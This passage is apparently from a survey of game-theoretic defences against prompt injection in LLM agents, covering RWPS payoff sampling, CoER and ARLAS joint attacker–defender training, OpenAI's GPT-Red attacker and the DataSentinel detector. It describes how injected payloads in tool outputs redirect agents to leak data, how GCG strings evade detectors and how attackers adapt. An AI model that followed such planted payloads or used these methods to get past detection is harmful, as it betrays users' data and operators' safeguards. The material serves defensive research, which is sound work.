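ANSG takes its PSRO procedure from CyGym, where a move can target any subset of the devices, so the training step has far too many moves to compare. Lanier and Vorobeychik have the software rate the possible moves for each device separately, pick one of the best few, and merge the picks into a joint move. This can miss a move that helps only in combination, such as an attack on two devices that are each only mildly vulnerable. They accept this because the procedure needs only a better response at each round. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) introduced a version of the training step called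 MetaDOAR, which achieved a higher payoff per device than every alternative tested in CyGym networks of 10 to 10,000 devices.

### Spending fewer simulator runs

Better training does not make step 1 faster. Pools of *k* policies per side have *k*² pairings, and adding one policy to each side creates 2*k* + 1 new ones. When the pools grow from 3 policies to 14, the matrix grows from 9 payoff entries to 196. At four simulator runs per entry, that is 784 runs in total, and pools of 100 would need 40,000. Solving the matrix takes only milliseconds. Developers can speed up a simulator, but usually by leaving out detail about machines and traffic, and the simulation may not be worth running without that detail.

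In Regret-Weighted Payoff Sampling (RWPS), Lanier and colleagues keep the simulator unchanged but run it for only some of the pairings. Regret is what a player loses by not switching to its best alternative, and the exploitability of a pair of strategies is the larger of the two players' regrets.

RWPS first predicts the missing payoffs. Each policy gets a numerical fingerprint, for example a summary of what it does in 32 sample situations. Three small neural networks then learn to predict the payoffs of a pairing from the two policies' fingerprints, using every payoff simulated so far in the run. Each network trains on a different random resample of this data, and RWPS uses the spread between their predictions to measure uncertainty.

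The next step is to decide which pairings to simulate. RWPS gives the pairing of defender policy *i* with attacker policy *j* the score

*p̃ᵢ* × *q̃ⱼ* × *σᵢⱼ*,

where *σᵢⱼ* is the spread of the predictions, and *p̃ᵢ* and *q̃ⱼ* estimate how often each side uses the policy in equilibrium. A pairing scores highly only if the equilibrium uses it and its payoff is uncertain. If no equilibrium strategy uses a policy, an error about its payoff against another unused policy cannot affect the result, however large the error is.

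The equilibrium is unknown at this point, but solving a matrix takes little compute, so RWPS solves 32 variants of the game. Each variant includes a random 80% of the policies, with missing payoffs drawn at random around their predicted values. RWPS then averages the resulting mixtures separately for each side. If one variant pairs defender policy 1 with attacker policy 1, and another pairs policy 2 with policy 2, multiplying the two averages also gives weight to the cross pairings, 1 with 2 and 2 with 1, which are the pairings that could show which variant is right. RWPS also blends each average with a uniform distribution, so that every policy keeps some weight even if all the variants are wrong in the same way.

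Finally, RWPS picks 15% of its simulations at random. Two policies can behave identically in all the sample situations and differently elsewhere, so a harmless attacker and a devastating one may share a fingerprint. Lanier and colleagues prove that any deterministic rule relying only on fingerprints and past payoffs can miss the devastating attacker unless it simulates the full matrix. In their tests, varying the random share between 0 and 30% made little difference, because none of the games contained such a pair of attackers.

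### Which errors can change the answer

RWPS leaves some predictions badly wrong on purpose, and the standard theory counts this heavily against it. Karl Tuyls and colleagues had proved that an equilibrium of an estimated game has an exploitability in the true game of at most twice the largest payoff error anywhere in the matrix. Lanier and colleagues replace the largest error with an average, weighted by how often the opponent uses each policy. If the solver finds an exact equilibrium of the estimated game, then

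defender's regret ≤ 2 × maxᵢ Σⱼ *qⱼ* |*D̂ᵢⱼ* − *Dᵢⱼ*|,

where *qⱼ* is the probability that the attacker plays policy *j*, *D̂ᵢⱼ* is the defender's estimated payoff and *Dᵢⱼ* the true one. The attacker's regret has a matching bound. The factor of two allows for errors in both directions: the estimates may make an alternative look worse than it is, and may make the chosen mixture look better.

Suppose payoffs run from 0 to 1 and the attacker uses 2 of its 21 policies at equilibrium. The defender's estimates are off by at most 0.02 against those two policies and by as much as 0.4 against the others. The weighted bound then limits regret to 0.04, compared with 0.8 under the older bound.

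The same reasoning gives the number of payoff entries that matter. To check whether the defender could gain by switching, one needs the payoff of each of its *n_D* policies against each of the *s_A* policies in the attacker's mixture. To check the attacker, one needs each of its *n_A* policies against each of the *s_D* policies in the defender's mixture. Pairings in which both policies belong to the mixtures appear in both lists, so the total is

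*B\** = *n_D s_A* + *n_A s_D* − *s_D s_A*.

For pools of 21 policies and mixtures of 2, this is 42 + 42 − 4 = 80 of the 441 entries, or 18%. For mixtures of 12, it is 252 + 252 − 144 = 360, or 82%, which saves little. The mixtures are unknown until the game is solved, but the 32 trial solutions provide an estimate. If simulating the chosen entries changes the equilibrium, one can simulate the entries that the new mixtures require and solve again. For pools of this size, this ends within 42 rounds.

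The weighted bound contains the true payoffs, so an analyst cannot evaluate it for a real problem. Lanier and colleagues also derive a certificate that can be computed from simulated payoffs alone. It assumes the maximum payoff for unsimulated entries and adds a margin for noise. The certificate held in all 48 test runs but was loose, at about 0.94 on two games and 0.52 on another, when the actual exploitability averaged between 0.017 and 0.062. On a scale where 1 is the whole payoff range, a guarantee of 0.94 is almost worthless. Getting it down to 0.05 would take 408 runs for each of 80 entries, about eighteen times as many runs as simulating the whole matrix at four runs per entry. The paper concludes that an analyst can state how exploitable a defence is without simulating the full game, but with the numbers of runs it recommends, this is true only in a weak sense.

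### Tests on games with known answers

Lanier and colleagues used two kinds of synthetic game so that they could measure exploitability against the complete game. In the first, each policy has a hidden quality, and a simple formula computes the payoffs from the qualities of the two players' policies. The second is Colonel Blotto, in which each player has 21 ways to distribute five soldiers over three fields that are worth different amounts to the two sides. Twelve rounds of PSRO enlarged each side's pool from 3 to 14 policies. The results below are averages over sixteen runs with different random seeds.

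| Method of filling the matrix | Exploitability, hidden-quality game | Exploitability, Colonel Blotto | Simulator runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWPS | 0.024 | 0.082 | 256 |
| Minimum-regret-first search | 0.091 | 0.222 | 256 |
| Information-gain search | 0.113 | 0.276 | 256 |
| Random choice, flat guess for the rest | 0.113 | 0.293 | 256 |
| Progressive sampling | 0.223 | 0.627 | 256 |
| Full rebuild (every entry simulated) | 0.036 | 0.045 | 784 |

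RWPS beat every other method that had the same budget. Its lead over the full rebuild on the hidden-quality game is not statistically significant, so it seems to have done about as well with a third of the runs. On Colonel Blotto the full rebuild was clearly better. The count of relevant entries predicts this difference, since the hidden-quality game has mixtures of 2 policies and Colonel Blotto has mixtures of 12.

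Progressive sampling did badly because it is meant for much larger budgets. It stops simulating an entry only after showing that the entry is irrelevant, and one published version starts with 294 runs per entry. Minimum-regret-first search concentrates on the most stable pairing found so far and its alternatives. It does better than RWPS at low budgets when the pool is fixed and there is no history to learn from. RWPS also did worse in the first round here, at 0.262 against 0.180, but did better than minimum-regret-first search as past simulations accumulated.

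Most of the gain came from prediction. On the hidden-quality game, when entries were chosen at random, replacing the flat guess with the learned predictions cut exploitability from 0.113 to 0.058. Adding the score cut it further to 0.024. The split was almost the same on Colonel Blotto, where prediction accounted for 62% of the improvement and the score for 38%.

Predicting some of the payoffs can even give a less exploitable solution than simulating all of them. In a separate test on the hidden-quality game, simulating only the 80 relevant entries gave an exploitability of 0.017, compared with 0.033 for simulating all 441. Simulated payoffs are noisy with only four runs per entry, and the payoffs in this game follow a pattern simple enough for the predictions to average out much of that noise. The same approach on Colonel Blotto gave 0.062, compared with 0.043 for full simulation, so the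 advantage disappears when the pattern is complicated.

### Tests on network simulators

The ANSG experiment was much smaller. It enlarged the pools once, from 6 to 7 policies per side, with 36 payoff entries already simulated and 13 still to simulate. Over sixteen seeds, RWPS reached the lowest exploitability on the chart after simulating one new entry. A version that made the same predictions but chose entries at random needed four. Random sampling with a flat guess and minimum-regret-first search each needed most of the 13.

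This is good evidence for the score, because the two versions of RWPS differed only in which entries they evaluated, but it isn't evidence for the learned predictions. The policies had no behavioural fingerprints, only labels to tell them apart. The neural networks predicted the 13 missing entries less accurately than a flat average did, so Lanier and colleagues replaced them with a simple model that gives each policy a general level of performance. Evaluating one entry was enough, which also suggests that a single payoff determined the equilibrium of this pool, and that may not be typical. The results are in raw payoff units rather than fractions of the payoff range, so they can't be compared with those from the synthetic games.

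On CyGym, with pools of 6 policies and 11 entries to simulate, RWPS again had the lowest exploitability at the smallest budgets. Choosing entries at random worked nearly as well as choosing them by the score, so most of the advantage there came from prediction. On a third simulator, Cyberwheel, RWPS had no advantage. Every method that simulated any entries had a final exploitability within about 0.015 of zero. The payoffs in that pool differed by less than the simulator's noise, so it hardly mattered which entries a method chose.

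### What low exploitability means here

In the ANSG test, exploitability is the most that either side could gain by switching to another of the seven policies in its pool, so attacks outside the pool don't count. The earlier example with a quiet and a loud goal shows how much this measure can miss. Suppose the attacker's pool contains only the loud goal and not injecting, and the defender loses 10 for every missed injection. In equilibrium the defender audits 8/9 of documents, the attacker pursues the loud goal in 1/9 of them, and the defender loses about 1.11 per document. Exploitability measured on the pool is zero, but the quiet goal, which is outside the pool, is worth 4 − 3 × 8/9 = 1.33 to the attacker. If the attacker switches to it, the defender's loss rises to 6.44.

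Wang, Ma and Wellman (2021) examined this problem in *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*. Regret measured against a set of generated strategies can understate the true regret but never overstate it. In simplified poker, where they could compute exact best responses, some strategies with high true regret looked good when tested only against the generated ones. The understatement also varied enough between methods to rank them in the wrong order.

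PSRO is supposed to close such gaps, because the quiet goal is the attacker's best response and the next round of training should find it. With policies as complicated as ANSG's, training may miss it, and PSRO would then stop too early. One check is to train a fresh attacker against the finished defence. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) proposes this because exact best responses are infeasible to calculate in large games. An opponent trained with its method learned to exploit an agent built with AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught board-game program. Even if a fresh attacker finds nothing, a better-trained one might still succeed.

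Low exploitability is also a weaker guarantee for the defender in a general-sum game than in a zero-sum one. Lanier and colleagues recommend deploying the defender's equilibrium strategy because no attacker can exploit it by more than its exploitability. That bound would limit the defender's loss in a zero-sum game, but in a general-sum game it limits only what the attacker gains by switching strategies. At the equilibrium of the original audit game, for example, the attacker earns 0 whether it injects or not, but if it injected into every document, the defender's loss would rise from 1 to 4 per document. In their work on CyGym, Lanier and Vorobeychik acknowledge that an equilibrium defence need not do well against other attackers, though theirs generally did.

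The game may also have several equilibria, and PSRO returns one of them. Lanctot and colleagues warn that in general-sum games, policies trained against a single equilibrium can overfit to it. An operator who deploys the defender's strategy from that equilibrium cannot make attackers play the corresponding attack strategy.

Errors in the simulator may matter more than any of this. The weighted bound applies to any difference between the matrix payoffs and the true ones, including differences that arise because the simulator doesn't match real agents, although Lanier and colleagues do not study that case. If the simulator is wrong by 0.1 of the payoff range about policies the opponent uses, the true regret can reach 0.2 of that range even with a perfect solver and a complete pool. That is about three times the gap between RWPS and its nearest rival on the hidden-quality game. The ANSG experiment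 tested the solver, not auditing, resetting or any other defence against injection.

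## Injection during a single task, with attacker and defender trained together

Injections in ANSG contain no text. In other games, one language model writes the payload and another reads it in the middle of a task. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built such a game in *CoER* and used it to train both models. The defender is the agent itself and has no audits or resets, so its only defence is what it does after reading the payload.

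### The game inside one task

Each play of the game is one task, such as buying an item from an online shop, which the agent carries out through a series of tool calls. Some tool outputs contain injection sites, where the attacker can insert text. When the agent receives such an output, the run pauses while the attacker writes a payload for the site. The agent then reads the payload along with the genuine text around it and continues the task. Each site can be used only once, and only if the agent opens the content that contains it, so the agent's choices help determine how many moves the attacker gets.

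This is a stochastic game with partial observability. The attacker is given the exact tool call or output it has to cause. It also sees the user's task, the agent's visible messages and tool calls, the text around the injection site, its own earlier payloads, and a signal that its goal is still unmet. It doesn't see the agent's private reasoning, the system prompt, or injection sites the agent hasn't reached yet. The agent sees its instructions, the task and the tool outputs, but nothing marks which words came from the attacker. Neither side has any memory of earlier tasks.

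Many real attackers would see less than this, because someone who plants a payload on a web page usually can't watch what the agent does next. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the full view helps by running a trained attacker against the untrained agent, with at most three injections per task. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from 38.8% with the full view to 29.6% when the attacker saw neither the run so far nor its own earlier attempts, so most of the attacker's success didn't depend on that information.

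When the run ends, two automatic checks use the record of tool calls or the final state of the environment to test whether the attacker's goal was achieved and whether the user's task was completed. Both can happen in the same run, as when an agent completes a purchase but also leaks a one-time password. The main measure of success is therefore safe completion, the share of runs in which the agent finishes the task and the attack fails.

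| Outcome | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Attack fails, task completed | 1 | 0.05 |
| Attack fails, task not completed | −0.2 | 0.05 |
| Attack succeeds, task completed or not | −1 | 1 |

The 0.05 is a bonus for writing payloads in the required format, and an attacker that fails without using that format gets 0. The game is general-sum because the two payoffs add up to 1.05 in the first row, −0.15 in the second and 0 in the third. When an attack fails, the defender's payoff depends on whether it finished the task, but the attacker's does not, so the attacker gains nothing by only preventing the defender from finishing.

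*AgentSafeEvo* (2026) also trains an attacker and a tool-using agent together, but it sets the attacker's reward to the negative of the defender's average reward. Because the defender's reward includes usefulness, the attacker can increase its own reward by making the agent fail at its task. This fits an attacker who wants to disrupt the agent's work better than one who wants to steal, because a thief gains nothing from an unfinished shopping order.

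CoER's attacker faces no penalty for a failed attack, so it always does at least as well by injecting as by not injecting. The audit game's penalty for being caught made deterrence possible. CoER's game can measure how well an agent resists attacks but not how often anyone would choose to attack it.

### How much risk the payoffs reward

An agent that suspects an injection can carry on with the task or give up. Let *c* be the chance that carrying on ends in compromise, and assume for now that it otherwise ends in safe completion. Carrying on is then worth, on average,

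(1 − *c*) − *c* = 1 − 2*c*,

against −0.2 for giving up. Carrying on pays better whenever 1 − 2*c* > −0.2, which means whenever *c* is below 60%. An agent that maximised this payoff would accept a 59% chance of compromise to avoid leaving the task undone.

Attempts can also fail harmlessly. If *s* is the chance of safe completion, the average payoff is

*s* − *c* − 0.2(1 − *s* − *c*) = 1.2*s* − 0.8*c* − 0.2.

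Continuing is now better than giving up whenever *s*, the chance of safe completion, is more than two thirds of *c*, the chance of compromise. For example, an attempt is worth making even with a 20% chance of safe completion and a 25% chance of compromise.

The same formula can be used to rank whole agents. The untrained agent completed 39.6% of attacked tasks safely and attackers compromised it in 41.3%, for an average payoff of about −0.06. Zhang and colleagues also tested one version of Lifelong Defender, a model that another group had trained to resist jailbreaks. Attackers compromised it in only 2.4% of cases, but it safely completed only 5.0%, so its average payoff was −0.16, lower than the untrained agent's.

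Penalising safe failure makes sense because an agent could otherwise avoid compromise without penalty by doing nothing. But the size of the penalties sets the agent's tolerance for risk, so they should depend on what the agent can do. If the penalty for compromise is *K* and the other two payoffs stay the same, the threshold is 1.2/(1 + *K*). It falls to 20% when *K* is 5, and an operator who would accept no more than a 5% risk needs a *K* of 23. CoER also applies the same penalty to every compromise, whether the agent leaks a phone number or sends money, whereas ANSG gives each goal its own value.

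The 60% threshold describes the behaviour that the payoffs reward, but the trained agent may behave differently. An agent that can recognise a payload, ignore it and finish the job has a low *c* and faces no hard choice. The threshold matters when the agent cannot separate the task from the attack.

### Three stages of training

According to *PIPETTE* (2026), defenders commonly run an automated attacker against the starting model, collect the payloads that work, and train the model to resist them. Those payloads exploit weaknesses the model had before training. In joint training, the attacker keeps learning, so the defender faces attacks on its newer versions.

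Both of CoER's players start from Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model. Each has its own copy, and training changes the copies separately.

The first stage trains the attacker to imitate successful attacks, because an attacker that receives its payoff only at the end of a run, and seldom wins, learns little about what to do differently. Zhang and colleagues had two larger models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Seed2.0, write attacks on the untrained agent, and kept the 3,995 conversations in which the attack succeeded. They trained the small attacker on these conversations, including the failed attempts that came before a successful one.

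In the second stage, both models learn by reinforcement from playing the game. The training set has 12,705 task configurations, a quarter of them with no attack so that the agent also practises ordinary work. In the attacked tasks, the system picks the players as follows:

- In 40% of runs, the current attacker plays the current defender, and both learn.
- In 25%, a past attacker plays the current defender, and only the defender learns.
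- In 25%, the current attacker plays a past defender, and only the attacker learns.
- In the remaining 10%, the current defender faces fixed attack templates.

Past players are frozen copies saved during training, with up to four per side in use at a time. Copies that perform better are more likely to stay in use. Training against past players exposes the defender to older attacks it might otherwise stop resisting, and the attacker to more varied defender behaviour.

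The third stage trains only the defender, by imitation rather than through a game. The trained attackers, now frozen, attack two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, while those models do the training tasks. The selection keeps only runs in which the stronger model finishes the task safely. The small defender then learns to imitate 5,760 such demonstrations, 853 of which contain no triggered attack. Demonstrations provide the correct action at every step, which is more detailed feedback than the measure of a whole run's success used in reinforcement learning.

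### Which stage did the work

The main test has 1,187 adaptive cases across seven kinds of work, including banking, travel and software development. The attacker keeps fixed weights but still revises its payloads within each task. The figures below are averages over three evaluation seeds. All three use the same trained models, so they do not measure how much the results would vary with retraining.

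| Defender | ASR | Safe completion under attack | Completion without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.3% | 39.6% | 77.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on fixed templates only | 31.0% | 46.7% | 75.6% |
| Joint training without past opponents | 28.1% | 52.9% | 80.0% |
| Joint training with past opponents | 25.8% | 54.8% | 79.2% |
| All three stages | 0.2% | 76.2% | 80.5% |

Most of the fall in ASR came from the last stage, imitation of stronger models, which reduced it by 25.6 percentage points. Joint training with past opponents had already reduced it by 15.5 points, of which the past opponents accounted for only 2.4. Training against a live attacker with past opponents did 5 points better than training against fixed templates, a modest gain for a setup that ran on 56 GPUs.

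The teachers were already hard to attack. GLM-5.2, which supplied four fifths of the demonstrations, had an ASR of 0.4% in the same test. GPT-5.4, which had no CoER training, had 0.8%. The attacker had trained against Qwen3.5-9B, so a different attacker might well do better against these larger models. Even so, the final defender's 0.2% is probably due in large part to copying a model that already resisted these attacks.

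The joint training still has some use. Zhang and colleagues isolated its contribution in a further experiment with four versions of the last stage. They varied which model received the demonstrations and which attacks the teachers faced, but kept the teachers and the amount of data the same.

| Model before the last stage | Attacks faced by the teachers | ASR | Safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|
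| Untrained | Fixed | 15.0% | 59.0% |
| Untrained | Jointly trained attackers | 6.0% | 67.0% |
| Jointly trained | Fixed | 9.0% | 65.0% |
| Jointly trained | Jointly trained attackers | 0.3% | 75.4% |

The first row uses no joint training, yet its ASR of 15.0% is well below the 25.8% from joint training alone. The other rows show that joint training helped in two ways: it produced a better starting model, and it produced attackers that drew more useful demonstrations from the teachers. Each added about 8 to 10 points of safe completion when the other was in place. The demonstrations look like the better place to start for a group that cannot run the whole pipeline.

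### New attackers against the finished defender

The attacker in the main test learned against earlier versions of the defender, so its 0.2% success rate doesn't measure how well a best response to the final version would do. As with ANSG, one check is to freeze the finished defender and train an attacker against it.

Zhang and colleagues took an attacker from the second stage and continued its reinforcement learning against the final defender. Among runs that reached an injection site, its attack success rate started at 0.36%, peaked at 0.59% (seven successful attacks), and then fell to between 0.19% and 0.35%.

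This is encouraging, but the attacker had few successes to learn from. At a 0.36% success rate, it won about once in 280 attempts, and the first stage was meant to prevent that shortage. The attacker was also the same kind of model as the defender and had already trained against earlier versions of it. An attacker that started with different strategies, or with a new set of successful examples, might find more attacks that work.

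A test with an independent attacker gave a much less favourable result. GPT-5.4 wrote payloads for 949 pairs of tasks and attack goals from the AgentLAB benchmark and could revise a failed payload once. Its ASR was 37.4% against the untrained agent, 15.8% after joint training and 14.1% after the last stage. The demonstrations therefore added little to the reduction here, though safe completion rose from 70.4% to 77.1% in the last stage.

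The reversal suggests that the last stage taught the agent to resist attacks that resembled the ones in its demonstrations. AgentLAB also has types of attack goal that were absent from training, so the new goals, as well as the new attacker, may explain the result. The resistance gained in the last stage did carry over to InjecAgent, a benchmark with fixed payloads that was excluded from CoER's training data. ASR on its stronger payloads was 22.7% for the untrained agent, 17.4% after joint training and 2.0% after the last stage. The agent seems to be weak against unfamiliar attackers that can adapt, which are the ones an operator should care about most.

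Repeated attempts also help the attacker. In another test, four attackers saved from the second stage each had two tries at every case. The share of cases with at least one success rose from 0.25% after one attempt to 1.26% after two, 3.12% after four and 4.97% after eight. Eight independent attempts at 0.25% would have reached about 2%, so the first attempt was unusually weak. A figure for one attempt therefore understates the risk from even a small group of attackers.

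Eight attempts is also a small number. *SecPO* (2026) tests its own trained defence with up to 800 attempts per task. It also reports an ASR of 94.0% for an earlier defence, Meta-SecAlign, under the most successful of three adaptive attacks, whereas the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign had an ASR of 9.7% in CoER's test. The tests differ in more than the attacker, and the 8-billion-parameter version completed only 13% of CoER's tasks even without an attack, so it may have been too weak to carry out some of the attackers' goals. Still, a gap this large is a good reason not to treat any one ASR as a property of the defender.

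### ARLAS

CoER extends ARLAS, an earlier system that Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), at Google and elsewhere, present in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety*. This is a different Wang from the one in the survey discussed earlier. They trained an agent to do tasks on web pages while holding invented private details, such as a password and an address. At every step, the attacker adds a payload to a random line of the page. The attacker wins if the agent puts any of those details into a tool call.

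The attacker and the agent first imitate successful runs by larger models, then learn together. The agent plays against attackers drawn at random from all those saved so far, while the attacker plays only against the latest agent. This is meant to help the agent remember old defences and to make the attacker look for new attacks instead of reusing ones that work only on outdated agents. CoER compares this one-sided use of past opponents with its own method in a single training run of each. ASR was 28.0% when only the agent faced past opponents, 28.5% when neither side did, and 26.4% when both did. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

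Wang and colleagues call their game zero-sum, but the published payoffs don't always sum to zero. If the agent leaks information, the attacker gets 1 and the agent gets −1. If the agent finishes the task, the agent gets 1 and the attacker gets −1. If the task fails or runs out of time, both get −1.

These payoffs also justify much more risk than CoER's 60% threshold allows. The agent receives −1 whether it gives up or leaks the password. An attempt with a probability *c* of a leak has an expected payoff of 1 − 2*c*, so the agent should carry on unless a leak is certain. Like CoER's attacker, ARLAS's attacker gains nothing by stopping the agent from working.

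Wang and colleagues report that attacks succeeded significantly less often against the trained agent than against the original model, and that the trained agent completed more of its tasks. But Zhang and colleagues cite ARLAS to support their claim that joint training can leave weaknesses for attackers to exploit. The test for leakage also searched only for the private details as literal text, so it might miss a password that the agent passed on in encoded form.

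### GPT-Red

OpenAI used joint training on a far larger scale, mainly to produce a strong attacker. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) started the attacker from GPT-5.5 and trained it with roughly as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on its recent production models.

The system usually pauses the defender's task at the injection point while GPT-Red works on a single attack. CoER's attacker, by contrast, can inject several times during a task and revise its payload each time. GPT-Red can change one tool output or a few unprivileged files. It tests drafts on the defender, sometimes with a full record of the response, and edits them before submitting a final draft, which is the only one that counts. The system rejects drafts that break the rules, for instance by altering text that a real outsider could not reach, and gives them a reward of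 zero. The defender then resumes its task, and its reward depends on resisting the attack and completing the work.

This attacker faces many defenders instead of one. In early runs with a single defender, attackers often settled on a narrow class of attacks. A larger group of defenders with different strengths gave the attacker a reason to look for each defender's weakness. In a test with nine frozen defenders, attacks written for one did not always work on the others.

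OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6, the production model it wanted to protect, on a mix of GPT-Red's attacks and ordinary tasks. Although GPT-Red and its practice opponents learned together, GPT-5.6 learned from an attacker trained on earlier models. OpenAI had already trained versions since GPT-5.2 on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors.

GPT-5.6 resisted some kinds of attack much better than others. Wallace and colleagues tested attacks that forge the model's own reasoning, the method that Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell linked to role confusion. GPT-5.1 had resisted 5.2% of these attacks, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for scenarios from a public contest, its success rate per attempt against GPT-5.6 was below 4%. But on attacks, datasets and a domain (agentic coding) that OpenAI had kept out of the training, GPT-5.6's resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%. Errors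 in the labels and scoring explain some of the shortfall. GPT-Red was also trained less on attacks that use images or build up over several turns, so GPT-5.6 may have had less practice against those.

GPT-Red was an adaptive attacker in the contest test because it could practise on GPT-5.6 before submitting each attack. However, its weights had been trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. Wallace and colleagues plan to use stronger defenders to train stronger attackers, but they don't report retraining an attacker against the finished GPT-5.6. CoER does include a test with an attacker retrained against the finished defender, though that attacker is much weaker.

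### Why joint training need not reach an equilibrium

Joint training trains each player against the opponents it happens to meet, and this doesn't always lead to a Nash equilibrium. Wang and colleagues describe how training can cycle. The agent learns to resist one kind of attack, so the attacker switches to a second kind. While learning to resist the second, the agent forgets how to resist the first, and the attacker switches back.

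Suppose, as an extreme case, that the agent can block only one of two kinds of attack at a time, and the other kind succeeds 60% of the time. An attacker who learns which defence the agent has when training stops can then succeed 60% of the time. If the agent instead chose between the two defences at random for each task, with equal probability, no attacker could succeed more than 30% of the time. This random choice is the agent's equilibrium strategy. No single round of the cycle produces it, because the best response to a known attack is always to block that attack.

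Training against past opponents helps because the agent meets both kinds of attack, and a real model may be able to learn both defences at once. The idea also has some theoretical support. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in a zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, if each player keeps choosing a best response to everything the opponent has done so far, the long-run frequencies of their choices approach an equilibrium. But Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that in a general-sum game the players can cycle forever. Robinson's result doesn't cover CoER, because CoER's game is general-sum, it uses a handful of past opponents instead of the full history, and each round of learning is a small improvement instead of a best response.

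Some systems come closer to best responses by training the attacker and defender in turns. In *MAGIC* (2026), which trains models to resist jailbreaks, the attacker stays frozen while the defender adapts to it, and then the attacker trains. This gives each player a stationary target, but the two could still cycle through strategies. PSRO goes further by computing an equilibrium mixture of the saved strategies and training against that mixture. CoER instead chooses past opponents by their average rewards, which depend on whom they happened to play.

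In OpenAI's experiments, joint training made steady progress. Later versions of the attacker did better than earlier ones against nearly every saved version of the defender, so the attacker was not simply forgetting old attacks as it learned new ones. An attacker trained alone did well mainly against the defender it had trained against. Steady progress is different from equilibrium, because a player that keeps improving still has ways to gain.

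CoER's training records also suggest that the contest between attackers and defender had not settled. Between the first and last quarters of the joint stage, the attackers' success rate in runs that reached an injection site rose from 29.3% to 39.9%, and the defender's average payoff fell from about 0.30 to 0.19. The defender was improving against fixed attackers over the same stage, so the attackers must have been improving faster. The mix of tasks and opponents also changed, which makes the trend hard to measure exactly.

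The last stage updated the defender again while the attackers stayed frozen. The final defender is a single model, so only the randomness of its outputs lets it switch between defences as the equilibrium agent does in the two-attack example.

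## Detecting injections when the attacker moves after the defender

In joint training both sides keep changing, but a deployed defence may stay the same for months, and attackers can study it before they write a payload. The defender therefore moves first. Moving first helped in the audit game because the attacker couldn't tell which documents the defender would audit. If a detector applies the same test to every document, the attacker knows which test a payload will face, so the detector has to withstand the best payload anyone can write against it.

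### A detector that is easy to hijack

*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector designed for this attacker. It extends a technique called known-answer detection and screens text before the application's own model reads it. The detector instructs a separate language model, the detection model, to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the text is clean, the detection model should repeat the key. If the text contains an injection, the detection model may follow that instead, so the detector flags the text when the key is missing from the output. Attackers may know the wording of the instruction, but they don't know the key, a random string of seven characters.

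A model that resists injections makes a poor detector, because it repeats the key whatever the text contains. Liu and colleagues tested StruQ and SecAlign, two models that other researchers had trained to ignore injections, as detection models against an adaptive attack. The models missed 99% and 95% of the contaminated texts, respectively. About one in twenty of the missed texts, which had failed to stop the model from repeating the key, then succeeded against the same model when it was doing the application's task.

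DataSentinel therefore trains the detection model to be more vulnerable to injection. This should be safe, because the software uses the model's output only to check for the key.

### The minimax objective

The training problem is a game between the detection model *g* and an attacker who writes a contaminated text *x*. Let *k* be the secret key, *f* the application's model and *y* the output the attacker wants from it. The loss ℓ is small when a model is likely to produce the desired output. Each model also receives its own instruction, which the notation here leaves out. The objective is

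min over *g* of { mean over task pairs of max over *x* [ −ℓ(*k*, *g*(*x*)) − *α* ℓ(*y*, *f*(*x*)) ] + *β* × mean over clean texts *c* of ℓ(*k*, *g*(*c*)) }.

The term −ℓ(*k*, *g*(*x*)) measures evasion. It is high when the detection model repeats the key despite the injection, so the attacker tries to raise it and the defender tries to lower it.

The term −*α* ℓ(*y*, *f*(*x*)) is high when the injection works on the application. The detection model does not affect this term, but the term restricts the attacker to texts that work as injections. Without it, the attacker could evade detection by writing something harmless.

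The *β* term penalises false alarms, which occur when the detection model fails to repeat the key after a clean text. Without it, the detection model could learn never to repeat the key, and the software would flag everything. The weights *α* and *β* balance the terms, and Liu and colleagues set both to 1.

The maximization is nested inside the minimization, so the attacker chooses *x* after seeing *g*. The simulated attacker also knows the key, which a real one would not. The game is effectively zero-sum because the players have exactly opposite interests in the evasion term, and each of the other terms depends on only one player's choice. The attacker, like CoER's, loses nothing by being caught.

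### Solving the game in rounds

Solving the inner problem properly would mean searching for the best text for every pair of legitimate and injected tasks, each time the detection model changes. Liu and colleagues simplify it. They start with 500 summarisation tasks and run three rounds, each with these steps:

1. Pick one task at random as the injected task and treat the other 499 as legitimate.
2. Keep the detection model fixed and search for a short string to place between the legitimate text and the injected task. The attacker has to use the same string for all 499 pairs.
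3. Keep the string fixed and update the detection model for 500 steps, so that it loses the key on contaminated texts and repeats it on clean ones.

The search in step 2 uses Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which repeatedly replaces tokens in the string with ones that should raise the attacker's objective. Each round, the search starts from the previous round's string and takes ten steps by default. Training takes about three hours on one GPU, and screening a text adds about 10% to the application model's running time.

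### The error rates

The tests used seven kinds of language task, such as spam detection and summarisation, as both the application's task and the attacker's. Against nine existing attacks, DataSentinel flagged at most 1% of clean texts and missed at most 7% of contaminated ones. Known-answer detection with an ordinary model flagged up to 10% of clean texts and missed up to 21% of contaminated ones.

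Liu and colleagues then tested an adaptive attacker that could rewrite the whole text and knew everything except the key. The attacker's task was always sentiment analysis (deciding whether a text is positive or negative). The table shows the share of contaminated texts each detector missed.

| Application's task | Ordinary detection model | Trained on fixed attacks | DataSentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
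| Duplicate sentence detection | 18% | 43% | 0% |
| Grammar correction | 29% | 31% | 3% |
| Hate speech detection | 34% | 24% | 6% |
| Natural language inference | 27% | 16% | 0% |
| Spam detection | 53% | 28% | 1% |
| Summarisation | 39% | 27% | 4% |
| Sentiment analysis | 93% | 96% | 87% |

Training against fixed attacks improved some results and worsened others, so most of the improvement seems to come from the attacker adapting during training. But an adaptive attacker isn't enough by itself. When Liu and colleagues used the same game to train a model that directly labels text as clean or contaminated, it flagged between 30% and 72% of clean texts as contaminated.

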